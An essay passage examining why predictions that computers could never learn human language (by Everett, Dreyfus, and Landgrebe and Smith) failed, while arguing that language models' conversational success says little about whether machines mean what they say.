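When Everett wrote in 2015 that no computer could learn a human language, he was describing the computers of the time. But in his last sentence he predicted that until AI recreated bodies, emotions and social roles, it would be good for little more than household gadgets and small robots with only "limited, trivial" conversation. That forecast was wrong, because language models can discuss almost anything people write about without having bodies or families.

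According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith claim in their book that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to give appropriate responses in any conversation taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the university announced the book. The following year, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably does give such responses, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

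These forecasts failed for much the same reason as Dreyfus's prediction about dictation. In each case, someone had a reasonable account of how people do something, or of why it is hard, and concluded that a machine would have to overcome the same difficulty in the same way. Dreyfus may have been right that people use bodily skills to recognise speech, but he wrongly assumed that no other method would work.

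Some forecasts that machines will never do something may still be correct. Events can refute such a forecast but can never finally confirm it, so any list of settled ones will contain only failures. Optimists have a poor record too. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Simon's 1957 claim that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but the programs that Dreyfus criticised over the following decade came nowhere near it.

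Everett's mistake weakens one of his reasons for thinking that artificial intelligence isn't real intelligence, because his defenders can no longer predict that a conversation with a machine will break down. But we can learn little from the success of language models about whether a machine means what it says, or would mind if its cousin stopped speaking to it. Everett's essay gave other reasons for doubting that, and a machine's skill at conversation doesn't refute them.
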